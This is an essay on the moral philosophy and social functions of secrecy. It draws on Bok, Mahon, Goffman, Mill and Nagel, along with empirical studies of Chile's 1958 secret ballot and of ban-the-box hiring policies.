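# The legitimate functions of secrecy

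## What is a secret, and is keeping one wrong in itself?

Secrecy is the practice of intentionally keeping information from someone. Families, doctors, courts, firms and governments all practise it, as does nearly every adult in an ordinary week. Moral philosophers have written far more about lying, and the modern discussion of secrecy relies heavily on one book, *Secrets* (1982), by the philosopher Sissela Bok, who had already published a study of lying. Bok wrote that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice", a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1982), whose reviewer noted that she trusted secrecy less in public life than in private.

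Almost everyone accepts that some secrets, such as plans for a surprise party, are fine and that others, such as the cover-up of a poisoning, are wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping a secret needs justification by default, even before anyone knows what the secret is or why someone is keeping it.

### Secrecy and its neighbours

A woman who is ten weeks pregnant has told only her partner and her doctor. When her mother visits, she puts the scan picture in a drawer. She is keeping a secret by Bok's definition, under which one keeps a secret from somebody by deliberately stopping information about a thing, or any evidence of it, from reaching that person. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon quotes this definition in *Secrets vs. Lies* and then criticizes it. A secret is always kept from someone, so the pregnancy is a secret from the mother but not from the partner. Telling some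 people what one does not tell others is called selective disclosure.

The definition needs a small repair. Bok goes on to speak of preventing the other person from learning the information, but Mahon points out that prevention can fail. Suppose the mother guessed a week ago, when her daughter turned down a glass of wine. The daughter is no longer preventing her mother from finding out, but she is still keeping a secret because she is trying to hide the pregnancy. The information doesn't have to be true, either. A woman who misreads a pregnancy test as positive and hides the result has a secret even though she isn't pregnant.

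Privacy is protection from unwanted access to one's person, life or information, and it does not depend on hiding anything. After a pregnant woman announces her news, it is no longer a secret, but a stranger on the bus who puts a hand on her belly still invades her privacy. Secrets also need not be personal (a trade negotiator hides what her country would concede). Philosophers disagree about how to define privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* describes accounts based on control over information and accounts based on control over access; secrecy differs from both. Dentith (2023), in *Secrets and Privacy*, distinguishes privacy from secrecy partly by effort, since a private person merely does not share information while a secretive person conceals it, and partly by what each can say when challenged. "You do not need to know" is a complete answer about a private matter,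 but Dentith thinks it typically needs further argument when the matter is a secret. People who cannot count on others to respect their privacy resort to secrecy to protect it. A woman who trusted her employer to ignore her pregnancy would have less reason to conceal it.

Confidentiality is a duty of the person who hears. A doctor may not pass on what a patient told her in trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Medicine*, the duty in medicine also covers the fact that a consultation took place. A receptionist who tells a patient's mother "she's in with the midwife" has therefore broken it.

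Anonymity hides a person's identity but not the information they share. If a pregnant woman uses an invented name to ask an internet forum about nausea at ten weeks, thousands of strangers learn about the pregnancy, but none of them can connect it with her. The secret ballot works the same way, since everyone sees the totals but not who cast which vote.

Then her manager asks her outright whether she is pregnant, and she says no. This is a lie because she believes the statement is false and makes it so that he will believe it. A lie requires a statement, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, nobody can strictly lie by omission. But she can deceive people without lying. If she orders tonic water in a gin glass so that her colleagues will think she is drinking, she has said nothing false, but she intends them to believe something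 false. Mahon would class that as deception, not as keeping a secret. The distinction matters because many complaints about secrecy are actually about this kind of deception.

### When one person knows more than another

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that another does not. A patient knows how much she really drinks, and her doctor knows what the liver test means. A voter knows how she will vote, while a canvasser can only guess. The seller of a house knows the lowest price she would take, and the buyer knows the most he would pay. Caulfield (2021) observes in *None of Your Business Ethics* that negotiation scholars take it for granted that the buyer may keep his maximum to himself, and argue only about how much he may bluff to protect it.

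Many asymmetries in knowledge involve no secret. A doctor knows more about medicine than her patients do, but she is not hiding her training from anybody. People lead separate lives and do different work, and they rely every day on strangers who know things they do not. Eliminating asymmetry altogether would require eliminating expertise and private thoughts.

The mere fact that A knows something B does not is no evidence of wrongdoing. Caulfield separates the question of who ought to have which information from the question of what a person may do to keep it from someone. Even when a secret is legitimate, the method of keeping it can be wrong. A pregnant woman is entitled to keep her news from her manager, but she does wrong if she forges a medical certificate to do so. The question of who ought to know usually has to come first, and answering it requires some idea of when unequal knowledge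 does harm.

A working definition, to be tested against cases: *an information asymmetry is harmful when it lets one party exploit or endanger another, or escape a check that it owes to others.*

Dentith gives an example of exploitation in which a dealer sells a stolen car and, when the buyer finds out, replies that the buyer should have asked where it came from. The dealer told no lie, but he kept quiet about precisely what the buyer needed to know to decide whether to pay. A landlord who knows that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide and says nothing endangers the tenant. To illustrate escaping a check, Caulfield cites a contrast between a hospital keeping patients' records from outsiders, which is good, and hiding malpractice, which is bad. A hospital that hides its malpractice avoids being held to account by the people it has injured.

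The woman's secret about her pregnancy is legitimate under this definition. Her manager may plan next spring's rota badly because he doesn't know, which is a nuisance to him, but nobody is exploiting or endangering him, and it is hard to see what check she is escaping.

The definition has significant weaknesses. "Exploit" is vague in borderline cases. Someone who recognises a valuable chair at a jumble sale and pays five pounds for it has profited from the seller's ignorance, and people disagree about whether that is exploitation or a reward for knowing about chairs. "Owes" is a bigger problem, because it presupposes an account of who may check on whom. An employer who believes that his staff owe him early notice of every absence will say that the woman is escaping a check, and the definition alone doesn't show that he is wrong. Judges have to settle such disputes. In *Legal secrets*, the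 legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele studied which secrets the common law lets people keep, and found that judges use equality as an important principle, whereas the economic theory of law holds that they maximise efficiency.

### Bok's presumption against lies, and none against secrets

Bok draws a line between lying and secrecy that most people would probably draw too. Lying, for her, is wrong unless something justifies it. Secrecy carries no such presumption: "Whereas every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not." (She means that not all of them do. Plenty still need it.)

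One explanation for the presumption against lying comes from Simpson (1992), who argues in *Lying, Liars and Language* that a lie combines intentional untruthfulness with an insincere invocation of trust. The liar asks the listener to rely on her word and abuses that reliance at the same time. When the woman tells her manager "no", she uses his trust in her to make him believe something false, whereas putting a scan picture in a drawer doesn't use anyone's trust.

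The view is widely held. Mahon finds versions of it among consequentialists, for whom "don't lie" and "keep secrets" are both decent rules of thumb, and among virtue ethicists, who do not think honesty requires indiscretion. Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, but even he thought it permissible to keep secrets.

### Mahon's challenge

Mahon thinks this common picture is mistaken about secrets. In his view, keeping a secret is also wrong unless something justifies it, though less wrong than lying.

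He gets there by narrowing what counts as a secret. Imagine chatting to a stranger on an aeroplane without mentioning one's salary or one's inoperable tumour. Bok's definition would seem to make secrets of both. Mahon says that this is mere reticence: there are conventions about what one tells strangers, and neither fact has any bearing on the conversation. Keep the same tumour from one's children and it may well be a secret. The distinguishing feature is relevance, which Mahon takes from the philosopher Paul Grice, one of whose maxims of conversation is to be as informative as the exchange requires. On Mahon's definition, A keeps a secret from B when the two are having an exchange and

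- A believes some piece of information, and believes that B does not;
- A believes that it is relevant to the current purposes of the exchange;
- A does not tell B.

Suppose two friends at a conference in New York are discussing what to do with a free afternoon. One knows that a new gallery has opened that the other would love, but he does not mention it, and she misses out. Mahon thinks the silence is wrong because it treats the friends unequally. The silent friend would want to be told if their positions were reversed, so by withholding the information he ranks himself above her merely because he is himself. Mahon does not think her loss makes the silence wrong, because a stranger whose conversation he merely overheard would miss out just as much, and it is far from clear that he would have to interrupt the stranger.

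Mahon recognises the obvious counterexamples, such as surprise parties, secret ballots, anonymous peer review and parents who will not reveal their baby's sex before the birth, which all seem blameless. He answers that each has a justification, which somebody has to supply, though it can be very weak. This makes him more moderate than the philosopher Don Fallis, who holds that leaving a person ignorant is arguably ethically equivalent to deceiving her, since both manipulate what she believes and so what she does. Mahon objects that Fallis cannot explain why silence towards the stranger on the plane differs from silence towards one's own children.

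Mahon and Bok disagree partly over what the word "secret" means. Mahon classes much harmless withholding as reticence before he judges secrets. A passenger who slips her scan picture into her bag to hide it from a nosy neighbour is keeping a secret in Bok's sense but being reticent in Mahon's. His definition also covers only people who are in an exchange. He grants that secrets exist outside one, but his argument does not deal with them, so it does not apply to a locked diary. Bok could accept much of Mahon's challenge and keep her own claim.

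But even the narrower claim looks too strong. Caulfield, writing about companies, saw that lists of harmless secrets prove little, because one can also list harmless lies. In a typical example, there is a good reason for the secrecy, and that reason might simply outweigh a wrong. A better test is a secret that there is no good reason to keep. Caulfield imagines telephoning Apple's in-house architect to ask how many lamps there are in the headquarters. She knows, and would lose nothing by telling him, but he thinks she is obviously not obliged to. If secrecy were wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh it, she would be obliged to tell him, since she has no reason not to. She would have to tell him if she had promised to, because breaking a promise is wrong *pro tanto*.

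Caulfield finds no duty to answer even if disclosure turns a profit, or if brain implants transmit the answer in a thousandth of a millisecond. He uses these cases to reply to the objection that answering always takes a little time. He adds that if so small a burden could cancel the duty, there was probably never one in the first place.

The intuition is not certain. An architect who has the number in front of her and nothing else to do, but still refuses to give it, seems a bit churlish, and perhaps she seems so because she does the caller a very small wrong. But the case raises a difficulty for Mahon. The lamps are relevant to the exchange, since they are all the caller wants to know about, so by Mahon's definition she is keeping a secret. Whether she wrongs the caller by refusing what she would want in his place depends on whether putting herself in his place includes taking on his curiosity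 about lamps. If it does, she wrongs him, and anyone who declines to answer an idle question wrongs the person asking. If it does not, she does him no wrong, and Bok is right that some secrets are innocent without any justification.

In the gallery case, there is a duty to speak because the two friends are deciding together how to spend the afternoon, and each may fairly expect certain things of the other. If they were rival dealers hunting for the same painter, the silence would look like ordinary business. Mahon is right, then, that withholding information can wrong someone even when nobody has lied or deceived, and that "you never asked" is often a bad defence. But he has not shown that every secret needs a justification.

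This determines who has to justify themselves first. Suppose the manager finds out at five months and demands to know why nobody told him. On Mahon's view, the woman owes him a reason, though a slight one might do. On Bok's view, he has to explain why he was entitled to know earlier. Bok's view seems the better starting point, with the burden passing to the secret-keeper once there are signs that her silence exploits or endangers someone, or lets her avoid scrutiny she is obliged to accept.

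Secrets need no general excuse, but their value has to be shown separately. It rests mainly on three functions: protection, autonomy and relationships. Keeping the pregnancy secret serves all three. A manager who does not know about it cannot pass the woman over for promotion because of it. She can decide what she wants to do before a dozen relatives tell her what they want. When she does tell someone, perhaps her sister, it will mean something to both of them partly because she has not told everyone else.

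## How does secrecy protect vulnerable people?

Secrecy protects vulnerable people by withholding information that more powerful people need in order to do them serious harm. A manager who doesn't want to promote pregnant women has to know which women are pregnant. A man who wants to find the wife who left him has to know where she went, and a landlord who wants to evict tenants for voting Socialist has to know who voted Socialist. Keeping this information from them makes the weaker person safer, even if that person is no stronger or richer than before.

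Concealment can prevent harm that the law forbids but mostly addresses only afterwards. A woman whose manager has passed her over has to notice, work out why, and prove the reason while still working for the man she is accusing.

The manager, the husband and the landlord use information differently. The husband is looking for one person. The manager is discriminating, or sorting people by a trait, and he can do that on a rough guess. The landlord is trying to coerce his tenants, so he needs them to believe that they will lose their homes if they vote Socialist but not if they vote Conservative. For that he has to be able to find out how each of them voted. Secrecy is much better at stopping the landlord than at stopping the manager.

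### Hiding an address

*Safe at Home* (2025), a law review note, begins with a Michigan woman who had tried four times to escape an abusive man. Each time, he found her new address. Addresses are easy to find because many American voter rolls are online, and utility companies hold addresses too. The American Prospect reported the case of Jessica Tunon, a survivor of stalking and sexual assault, who realised that anyone could look up her home address, as they could for every registered voter and business owner in Washington, D.C. Someone in her position can try to stay out of public records, but voting and getting a driving licence both create them.

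Address confidentiality programmes help people keep their home addresses from their abusers. An applicant usually fills in the form with a trained assistant, who also helps her with a wider safety plan. If the state approves, it gives her a substitute address and forwards her post to her home. State and local agencies and courts must use the substitute on new public records, so an abuser who looks through a new court file finds an address where she does not live. Washington State passed the first of these laws, partly out of concern that attackers were using public records to trace their victims. *Safe at Home* counts forty-two states with a programme, plus the District of Columbia. Some have extended theirs to the staff and patients of reproductive health clinics.

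The woman practises selective disclosure with help from a state office. The programme's staff know her address, and so does anyone she chooses to tell.

Address confidentiality programmes can't hide an address that an abuser already knows, so many of the statutes require the victim to live somewhere unknown to him. Missouri's programme does not delete existing records or help people to move or change their identities, according to the Missouri Secretary of State's *About Safe at Home*. Only five states (Indiana, Iowa, Maryland, Minnesota and Wisconsin) require every person and business to accept the substitute address. Some others bind utility companies, but a woman outside those five may still have to tell a private firm where she lives. The number of states with a programme doesn't show how many attacks the programmes prevent. The reasoning behind them is hard to fault, even though privacy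 at home can also hide abuse.

### Managing what other people know

Most people with something to hide get no help from the state. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described how people cope with attributes that discredit them in the eyes of others. He distinguished the discredited, whose stigma is visible or already known, from the discreditable, whose stigma is neither. A man with a badly scarred face has to deal with other people's reactions, while a man who once spent a year in a psychiatric hospital has to manage what they know, deciding with each new acquaintance whether to tell, how much, and when.

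Goffman noticed that people in this second position often tell most people nothing and a few people everything, and then rely on those few to help keep the secret. The former patient's wife, for example, knows, and she changes the subject when a colleague asks what he was doing that year. Goffman called it "passing" when a discreditable person gets others to take him for someone without the stigma.

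Concealing a stigma, which Goffman calls passing, protects someone from people who would refuse to hire him or let their children visit, but it is hard work. He must remember who knows what and watch for small slips that would mean nothing to anyone else. Anyone who finds out can blackmail him. Some stigmas also can't be hidden indefinitely. If a manager thinks badly of pregnant employees, a woman who is ten weeks pregnant is discreditable at work, Goffman's term for someone whose stigma is not yet known, but by the seventh month she can no longer conceal the pregnancy.

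Goffman's account supports the claim that concealment protects people, but it also suggests that concealment is a second-best remedy. The former psychiatric patient would be better off if nobody cared that he had been in hospital. Keeping his secret does not reduce the prejudice and may even help sustain it, since his colleagues never learn that the sensible man they work with was once a patient.

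### The secret ballot in Chile

Voters can't rely on each other to be that careful, so most democracies require ballots to be cast in secret. Chile's experience shows the effects of adopting this rule late.

Until 1958, Chile's political parties printed their own ballot papers. A man who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper, so it was fairly easy to tell how he had voted. On the big estates of the Central Valley, many workers were *inquilinos*, permanent labourers who lived on the landlord's land, often on better terms than they could find elsewhere. A landlord could expel an inquilino, whose family would then join the migrant poor.

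In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) model why landlords, rather than the parties themselves, controlled so many votes. A landlord can't watch his workers all day, so he gets them to work hard by paying more than they could earn elsewhere, which makes the job worth keeping. Economists call that surplus a rent. The threat of losing it can also control how a man votes. Suppose a place on the estate is worth 100 pesos a month more to a worker than his next-best option, and he would want 5 pesos to vote Conservative instead of Socialist. A party agent approaching him directly would have to pay the full 5. Because the worker already has so much to lose, the landlord can get the vote for less and then sell it to the party.

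A landlord can control a man's vote only if he can tell how the man voted. In Chile, a law of 31 May 1958 made this harder by replacing the parties' own ballot papers with a single official ballot that listed all the parties. This is known as the Australian ballot, because Australia first used one, in 1856. Both sides seem to have understood that the law could lose the Conservatives seats. They laughed when a Socialist senator told them during the debate that a secret ballot would leave them with two or three.

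Baland and Robinson tested the model on 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities, leaving out those where they couldn't match census districts to electoral ones. They mainly compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965. In 1957, right-wing parties did better where inquilinos made up more of the electorate. Where the inquilino share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher, the right-wing vote was 6.1 points higher. By 1965 this relationship had disappeared. The right-wing vote fell by 16.2 points in municipalities with fewer inquilinos than the median and by 30.3 points in those with more. In the province of Colchagua, it fell from 70.2 per cent to 22.5 per cent.

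These numbers require care because the agricultural census counted inquilinos but couldn't record how they voted or whether they were registered, and because far more Chileans were registered by 1965. Baland and Robinson therefore ran the analysis under six sets of assumptions. The result weakened only under the assumptions they found least plausible, and then only slightly. The link between inquilinos and right-wing votes was just as strong in 1949 and 1953 as in 1957, but it had weakened by 1961, the first parliamentary election after the reform. This timing is evidence against the rival explanation that the right was losing support in the countryside anyway.

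The Christian Democrats, founded in 1957, appealed to peasants in particular and could have drawn inquilinos away from the right whether or not the ballot was secret. But a party has little reason to court peasants whose landlords decide how they vote.

Land prices also provide evidence. If owning an estate meant controlling votes, buyers paid partly for those votes, and the price of land should have fallen when the ballot became secret. An early discussion paper by Baland and Robinson, from the same project, estimated that political rents made up 25 per cent of the value of Chilean land before 1958. Their later article, quoted by the economist Marc Bellemare in *Land and Politics*, found that land prices fell by about 26 per cent in areas where landlords had this kind of hold over their workers.

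### Mill's objection

*Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and the Secret Ballot* recounts how the philosopher Bentham campaigned for the secret ballot in Britain and Mill opposed it. Mill's opposition is surprising because he wrote *On Liberty*, but his argument is better than its reputation.

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argued that a vote is power over other people, and that since nobody has a moral right to such power, the voter holds it in trust for them. His vote therefore has "no more to do with his personal wishes than the verdict of a juryman", and since the public are entitled to an honest vote, they are entitled to know how he cast it. Mill thought that a secret ballot instead teaches the voter that the vote is his to use as he likes. He also thought that people behave worse when nobody can see them, and so vote more readily from malice or greed in secret,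 whereas someone who expects to have to explain his vote will at least look for a reason he can say aloud.

Mill was saying, in terms of the earlier definition of harmful asymmetry, that a secret voter escapes a check he owes to everyone else. One of his examples is forceful. Only men could vote at the time, and he imagined Parliament considering harsher penalties for men who beat their wives. Mill asked whether a voter's wife and daughters weren't entitled to know if he had supported a candidate who favoured those penalties.

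Mill accepted that a secret ballot is the lesser evil when powerful people can dictate how others vote, and he thought it had been essential in the late Roman republic. But he believed that this danger was passing in England, and that landlords could not impose their will for long on people who could all read and vote.

Mill's prediction proved largely wrong. Baland and Robinson note that landlords' influence was critical in rural British elections until the secret ballot was introduced in 1872, eleven years after Mill's book came out. Chile in 1957 is a harder case for him, because landlords still controlled votes in a society close to the one he had imagined. Chilean law let both men and women vote if they could read, though only about half of those who could register usually did.

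Lever (2007) argues in *Mill and the Secret Ballot* that Mill would have been wrong even if nobody had been threatening voters. She first objects to his idea that the vote is a trust. We normally hold things in trust for people who can't act for themselves, such as children, so it is odd to call a voter the trustee of other adults who have their own votes. She also objects that Mill treats voters like legislators. A legislator makes binding decisions for other people and has to answer to them, while a voter makes one choice among thousands or millions, which almost never settles the result. It therefore makes sense for legislators to vote in public and citizens to vote in secret.

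Mill worried that if voting is a right, a man is entitled to sell his vote. Lever replies that rights can come with duties. A right to free speech does not make it acceptable to incite a crime, and a right to vote can likewise come with a duty not to sell it. She also points out that public voting would force people who are shy, unsure of themselves or hold unpopular views to defend their choice to anyone who asked, and some would stay at home instead. We don't make people explain their religious beliefs to their neighbours, even when we think those beliefs are mistaken.

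Lever doubts that secrecy makes people vote more selfishly, but she leaves that question to others. It may do so a little, but Mill would still need a way to show a vote to the conscientious public without also showing it to the voter's employer, and there isn't one. He partly saw this problem, since he admitted that public voting may in practice make a voter answerable to one powerful person rather than to everyone. His argument is much stronger for people who do exercise power over others, such as legislators and ministers.

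### Why the voter must not be able to prove it

Lever concludes that citizens are entitled to keep their votes secret if they wish, but this entitlement is not enough to protect a tenant from a landlord.

If Chile's official ballot, introduced in 1958, had let voters take home a stamped copy of their marked paper, a landlord who wanted his workers to vote Conservative could have asked to see their copies. Workers who had voted Conservative would have had no reason to refuse, so he would have taken a refusal as a sign that the worker had voted for someone else. Mill wrote that as long as one man thinks himself entitled to dictate another's vote, he will take silence or an evasive answer as proof that the vote went the wrong way. Mill offered this as an objection to the ballot, because it would push voters into lying, but it is an argument for making secrecy compulsory.

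A secret ballot protects voters from pressure if nobody can take proof of their vote out of the polling station. A tenant can then lie to his landlord about how he voted, so the landlord learns nothing by asking. Someone who wants to buy votes can't check that he got what he paid for.

Voting by post weakens this protection. In the 2006 discussion *Secret Ballots* on the blog Crooked Timber, Peter Levine pointed out that anyone who can fill in a ballot at home can sell it, and that a husband or an employer may be watching. A photograph taken in the polling booth raises the same problem. The secret ballot also doesn't hide who turned up to vote. A landlord who can't tell how his workers vote can still pay the likely Socialists to stay at home, or frighten them into doing so. For this reason, Johnson and Orr argue in *Should Secret Voting Be Mandatory?* that voting should be compulsory as well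 as secret.

### When silence gives people away

The landlord and his stamped copies are an example of unravelling, in which voluntary disclosure by some people makes everyone else's silence incriminating, even if nobody makes a threat. The economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman worked out the theory independently around 1981.

Suppose five people apply for similar jobs. They would be worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to an employer, and each has a certificate that proves it. Nobody has to show the certificate. Employers pay anyone who shows it their proven value, and pay each of the others the average value of the applicants who have not yet shown theirs.

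If all five applicants stay silent, they each get 60. The applicant worth 100 can do better, so she shows her certificate. The average of the remaining four is 50, so the applicant worth 80 now does better by showing a certificate too, and so on down to the lower-valued applicants.

| Applicants still silent | Pay for staying silent | What the best of them gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 40 |
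| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

At the end only the applicant worth 20 is silent, so employers can infer exactly what she is worth. The same thing happens with other numbers, because in any silent group whose members are not all worth the same, the best is worth more than the average and so always has a reason to reveal her worth. All five applicants had a right to keep quiet, but it did not help the applicant worth 20, who needed it most.

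This result holds only if certificates are hard to fake, employers know that everyone has one, and disclosure is cheap. If showing a certificate costs 15, the process stops early. The applicant worth 60 still discloses, because 45 is better than 40, but the applicant worth 40 would be left with 25 and so stays silent and accepts 30. The applicant worth 20 then also gets 30, so a small expense or inconvenience in disclosing protects the applicants at the bottom.

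The legal scholar Scott Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argues that technology is removing this protection because it keeps making personal facts easier to prove. One American insurer gave drivers up to 25 per cent off their premiums if they accepted a monitor in the car and drove carefully. Once enough careful drivers have accepted, the insurer can start to assume that those who refuse are dangerous. Peppet also quotes an executive of a company that was installing iris scanners in the Mexican city of León, who expected everyone to join eventually and said, "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

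Privacy law usually tries to give people control over their own information. Peppet objects that someone who controls her information can come under pressure to hand it over. Forbidding a manager to ask about pregnancy does little for a pregnant applicant if other applicants bring negative test results to the interview. Peppet considers three kinds of rule that might prevent this: rules against asking for information, disclosing it, or using it. A compulsory secret ballot is a very strict rule against disclosure. Rules against asking are more common, and researchers have tested one of them in a large experiment.

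### Taking the question off the form

Many American job applications used to have a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal conviction. Campaigners wanted to "ban the box" so that employers would consider applicants before learning whether they had a record. They expected this to help black men in particular, who are more likely to have one. By 2016, 25 states and more than 150 cities and other jurisdictions had adopted some version of the policy.

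In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), the economist Amanda Agan and the legal scholar Sonja Starr tested whether it worked to ban the box on job applications that asks about criminal records. They worried that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record would guess at it from his race. They sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to real employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place banned the box in 2015. The jobs were low-paid and entry-level, mostly in shops and restaurants. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a name typical of black Americans and one with a name typical of white Americans, and chose at random which applicants had a felony conviction. They also varied whether the man had finished high school or passed the GED, an equivalency test, and whether he had spent a year out of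 work.

Campaigners for removing the criminal-record box from job applications were right that a record harms an applicant's chances. J-PAL's summary *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that employers with the box called back 8.2 per cent of applicants with a record and 13.4 per cent of those without. But the racial gap in callbacks grew when companies had to remove the box. White applicants to these companies had been 7 per cent more likely than black applicants to get a call (11.5 per cent against 10.7), a difference small enough to be chance. Afterwards they were 43 per cent more likely (14.8 per cent against 10.4).

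Agan and Starr attribute this to statistical discrimination, in which an employer who lacks information about an individual relies on beliefs about that person's group. Suppose an employer won't interview anyone he thinks is more than 25 per cent likely to have a criminal record, and believes that 40 per cent of young black applicants and 10 per cent of young white applicants have one. If the application includes the box, he turns away whoever ticks it. If it doesn't, he turns away every black applicant, including the 60 per cent he believes have no record, and interviews every white applicant, including those who have one.

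Real employers showed a similar but less extreme pattern. When job applications dropped the box asking about criminal records, white men with records gained a lot, much more than black men with records. Among men without records, only black men lost callbacks. Removing the box took away the only evidence a black applicant without a record could have used to correct an employer's guess that he had one.

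The results also suggest that employers greatly overestimated the racial difference in convictions. Having a GED instead of a high school diploma predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet employers treated the two qualifications alike. If they had been estimating the risk accurately, they would have given more weight to the qualification than to race.

The experiment measured callbacks, not jobs, and the researchers chose how many of their invented applicants had convictions. Starr told Mother Jones (*"Ban the Box" Helps Ex-Cons Find Work, but May Hurt Prospects*, 2016) that the overall effect on real black applicants depends on how many have records, because those who do may still benefit.

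Studies of actual employment disagree. The Washington Examiner's *Study* reports that the economist Jennifer Doleac found black and Hispanic men without college degrees significantly less likely to be employed after the box was banned. It also reports that Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found the policy helped low-skilled black workers and probably hurt women, who are less likely to have convictions and so lose an advantage when employers can't see criminal records. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, published a critique of the early studies that found harm. Employers may also check records later in hiring, so changing the application form may not change who gets the job.

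There is good evidence, at least for first callbacks, that banning the box makes employers use race to guess who has a criminal record, but its effect on who ends up with a job is still unclear. Agan and Starr conclude that the policy, on its own, is counterproductive for reducing racial disparities in employment.

Concealment worked so much better in Chile because a landlord can't coerce people by guessing how they voted. After 1958 he could still suspect a worker of voting Socialist and evict him. But if he evicts on suspicion, a suspected worker loses his home however he votes, so the threat no longer gives the worker a reason to vote Conservative. A guess, even a prejudiced one, serves an employer choosing between strangers nearly as well as the truth, because he isn't trying to change anyone's behavior.

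To stop an employer from guessing which applicants have criminal records, a rule would also have to hide the information he bases his guess on. J-PAL's summary mentions removing names from applications, though nobody had tested that in the United States. Agan and Starr suggest making a record matter less to employers, for example through larger tax credits for hiring people with records. They also suggest enforcing the laws against racial discrimination better, which they admit has always been difficult. Hiding pregnancy can cause the same problem. A manager who can't find out which applicants are pregnant may decide that any woman of thirty is a risk, which harms women who aren't pregnant and don't plan to be.

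## Does autonomy depend on being able to conceal things?

Autonomy is a person's ability to run her own life by reasons she accepts. Several philosophers think people would have much less of it if they could hide nothing, but they make different claims. Sissela Bok argues that people need some control over what others know to plan and act at all. Stanley Benn argues that a hidden watcher wrongs the person being watched even if that person never finds out and the watching has no consequences. Thomas Nagel argues that people whose private thoughts would appal each other can share a public life only by leaving most of those thoughts unspoken.

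Evidence could count against Bok's and Nagel's claims, which are about what people can manage, but no experiment could refute Benn's claim about how people ought to treat each other.

### Bok's four elements

Bok divides the case for control over secrecy into four elements of autonomy: identity, plans, action and property. In a passage quoted in Richard Lee's *Bok*, she says this control protects "what we are, what we intend, what we do, and what we own". She thinks the four elements are inseparable in practice, but they are easier to assess one at a time.

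Secrecy can protect a person's identity, plans, actions and property. A nineteen-year-old who has begun to doubt his parents' religion may need a year to find out whether he has really lost his faith. If his parents could read each doubt as it occurred to him, he would spend that year defending opinions he had not yet formed. An employee who plans to resign in June is in a weak position if her boss knows in March, because he can give the good projects to someone else. People also have to hide some actions as they carry them out. A woman leaving a violent husband may conceal her intention for months, but she also has to conceal the hour she spends packing. People may also hide property, such as a diary, or the place where they keep their savings.

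Bok's argument is clearest for plans, because anyone who learns of a plan early enough can stop it. Secrecy about property has the weakest link with autonomy, since a good lock would protect a person's savings just as well.

Bok claims only that people need *some* control over secrecy and openness. She doesn't claim that any particular secret is justified, so it is no objection that the argument about plans applies equally to a burglar's. Control over openness matters too. Until 2011, the United States armed forces discharged service members who said openly that they were gay, so gay soldiers had very little control over whether to keep their sexuality secret.

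Bok adds that with no such control people "could not remain either sane or free", which may be an overstatement. In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), the legal scholar and later judge Richard Posner wrote that people in poor societies apparently had very little privacy, because neighbours could watch each other's lives at first hand. Most of these people presumably stayed sane. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Margaret Mead and other anthropologists found various cultures protecting privacy through concealment, seclusion or secret ceremonies. Even a villager who has to dress in front of her relatives can keep her opinion of them to herself. Bok is probably right about a person who could conceal nothing at all, but that doesn't establish how much control people need to stay sane and free.

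### A watcher who leaves no trace

Benn's essay *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons* considers two people who retire to the bushes, where they expect nobody to see them. Benn thinks a man who secretly watched them would wrong them even if he told nobody, they never found out, and their lives went exactly as they would have otherwise.

His reason is that people choose what to do partly based on what they believe about their situation. The couple chose to do something unobserved. The watcher secretly made that impossible for his own purposes, so they could not take him into account, and he treated their choice as if it didn't matter. An ornithologist doesn't do this to a real bird, because the bird has no beliefs about whether it is alone.

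Posner would describe such cases differently. In a later essay, *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, he imagines a woman who learns that nude photographs of her were taken without her knowledge and that a stranger in a remote country saw them before they were destroyed. He accepts that her distress is a harm, but he thinks it has no rational basis and compares it to nightmares after a horror film.

The photographer seems to have wronged her before she heard about the photographs, since she is upset because of what he did. If her distress were the only thing wrong, nothing would have been wrong until she heard, and the person who told her would have done the damage. Benn can explain why the wrong came earlier, but Posner would have to add something to his account to do so.

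Benn's argument needs a limit. A neighbour who glances up and accidentally sees a woman undressing also makes her belief that she is alone false, but he has hardly wronged her. One way to set the limit is to look at the conventions people rely on. A peeping Tom depends on other people not looking into windows. If everyone looked, people would close their curtains and he would see nothing. He exploits his neighbours' trust, whereas the man who glances up and looks away respects it.

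Someone who watches covertly is also keeping a secret from the person he watches. By Benn's argument, the couple's wish to be unseen deserves protection but the watcher's concealment is wrong, so respect for autonomy doesn't always favour the person with something to hide.

### Nagel's cocktail party

Nagel's "Concealment and Exposure" (1998) describes two writers who meet at a party after one has recently published a hostile review of the other's book. Neither mentions it, and they talk rather stiffly about property prices. Both know about the review, so it is no secret, but they conceal how they feel about each other at that moment.

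Nagel thinks people can stay in each other's company if they leave a grievance unspoken. Once someone raises it, everyone present has to deal with it, and there may be no response that they can all accept. If nobody raises it, each of them can take it into account privately. He gives an example from Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, in which Maggie lets her husband see a broken bowl, and he understands from this that she knows about his affair. They never discuss it, and Nagel thinks their intimacy would not survive if they did.

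He also thinks that reticence protects the mind itself. Thoughts are far wilder than conduct (he writes of the "tropical luxuriance of the inner life"), and people would have to prune them severely if everyone could see them. Sex, grief, rage and the fear of death all require some freedom from the sense of being watched. A separate opinion in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* similarly claims that people who feel constantly observed come to feel guilty about thoughts they would never express.

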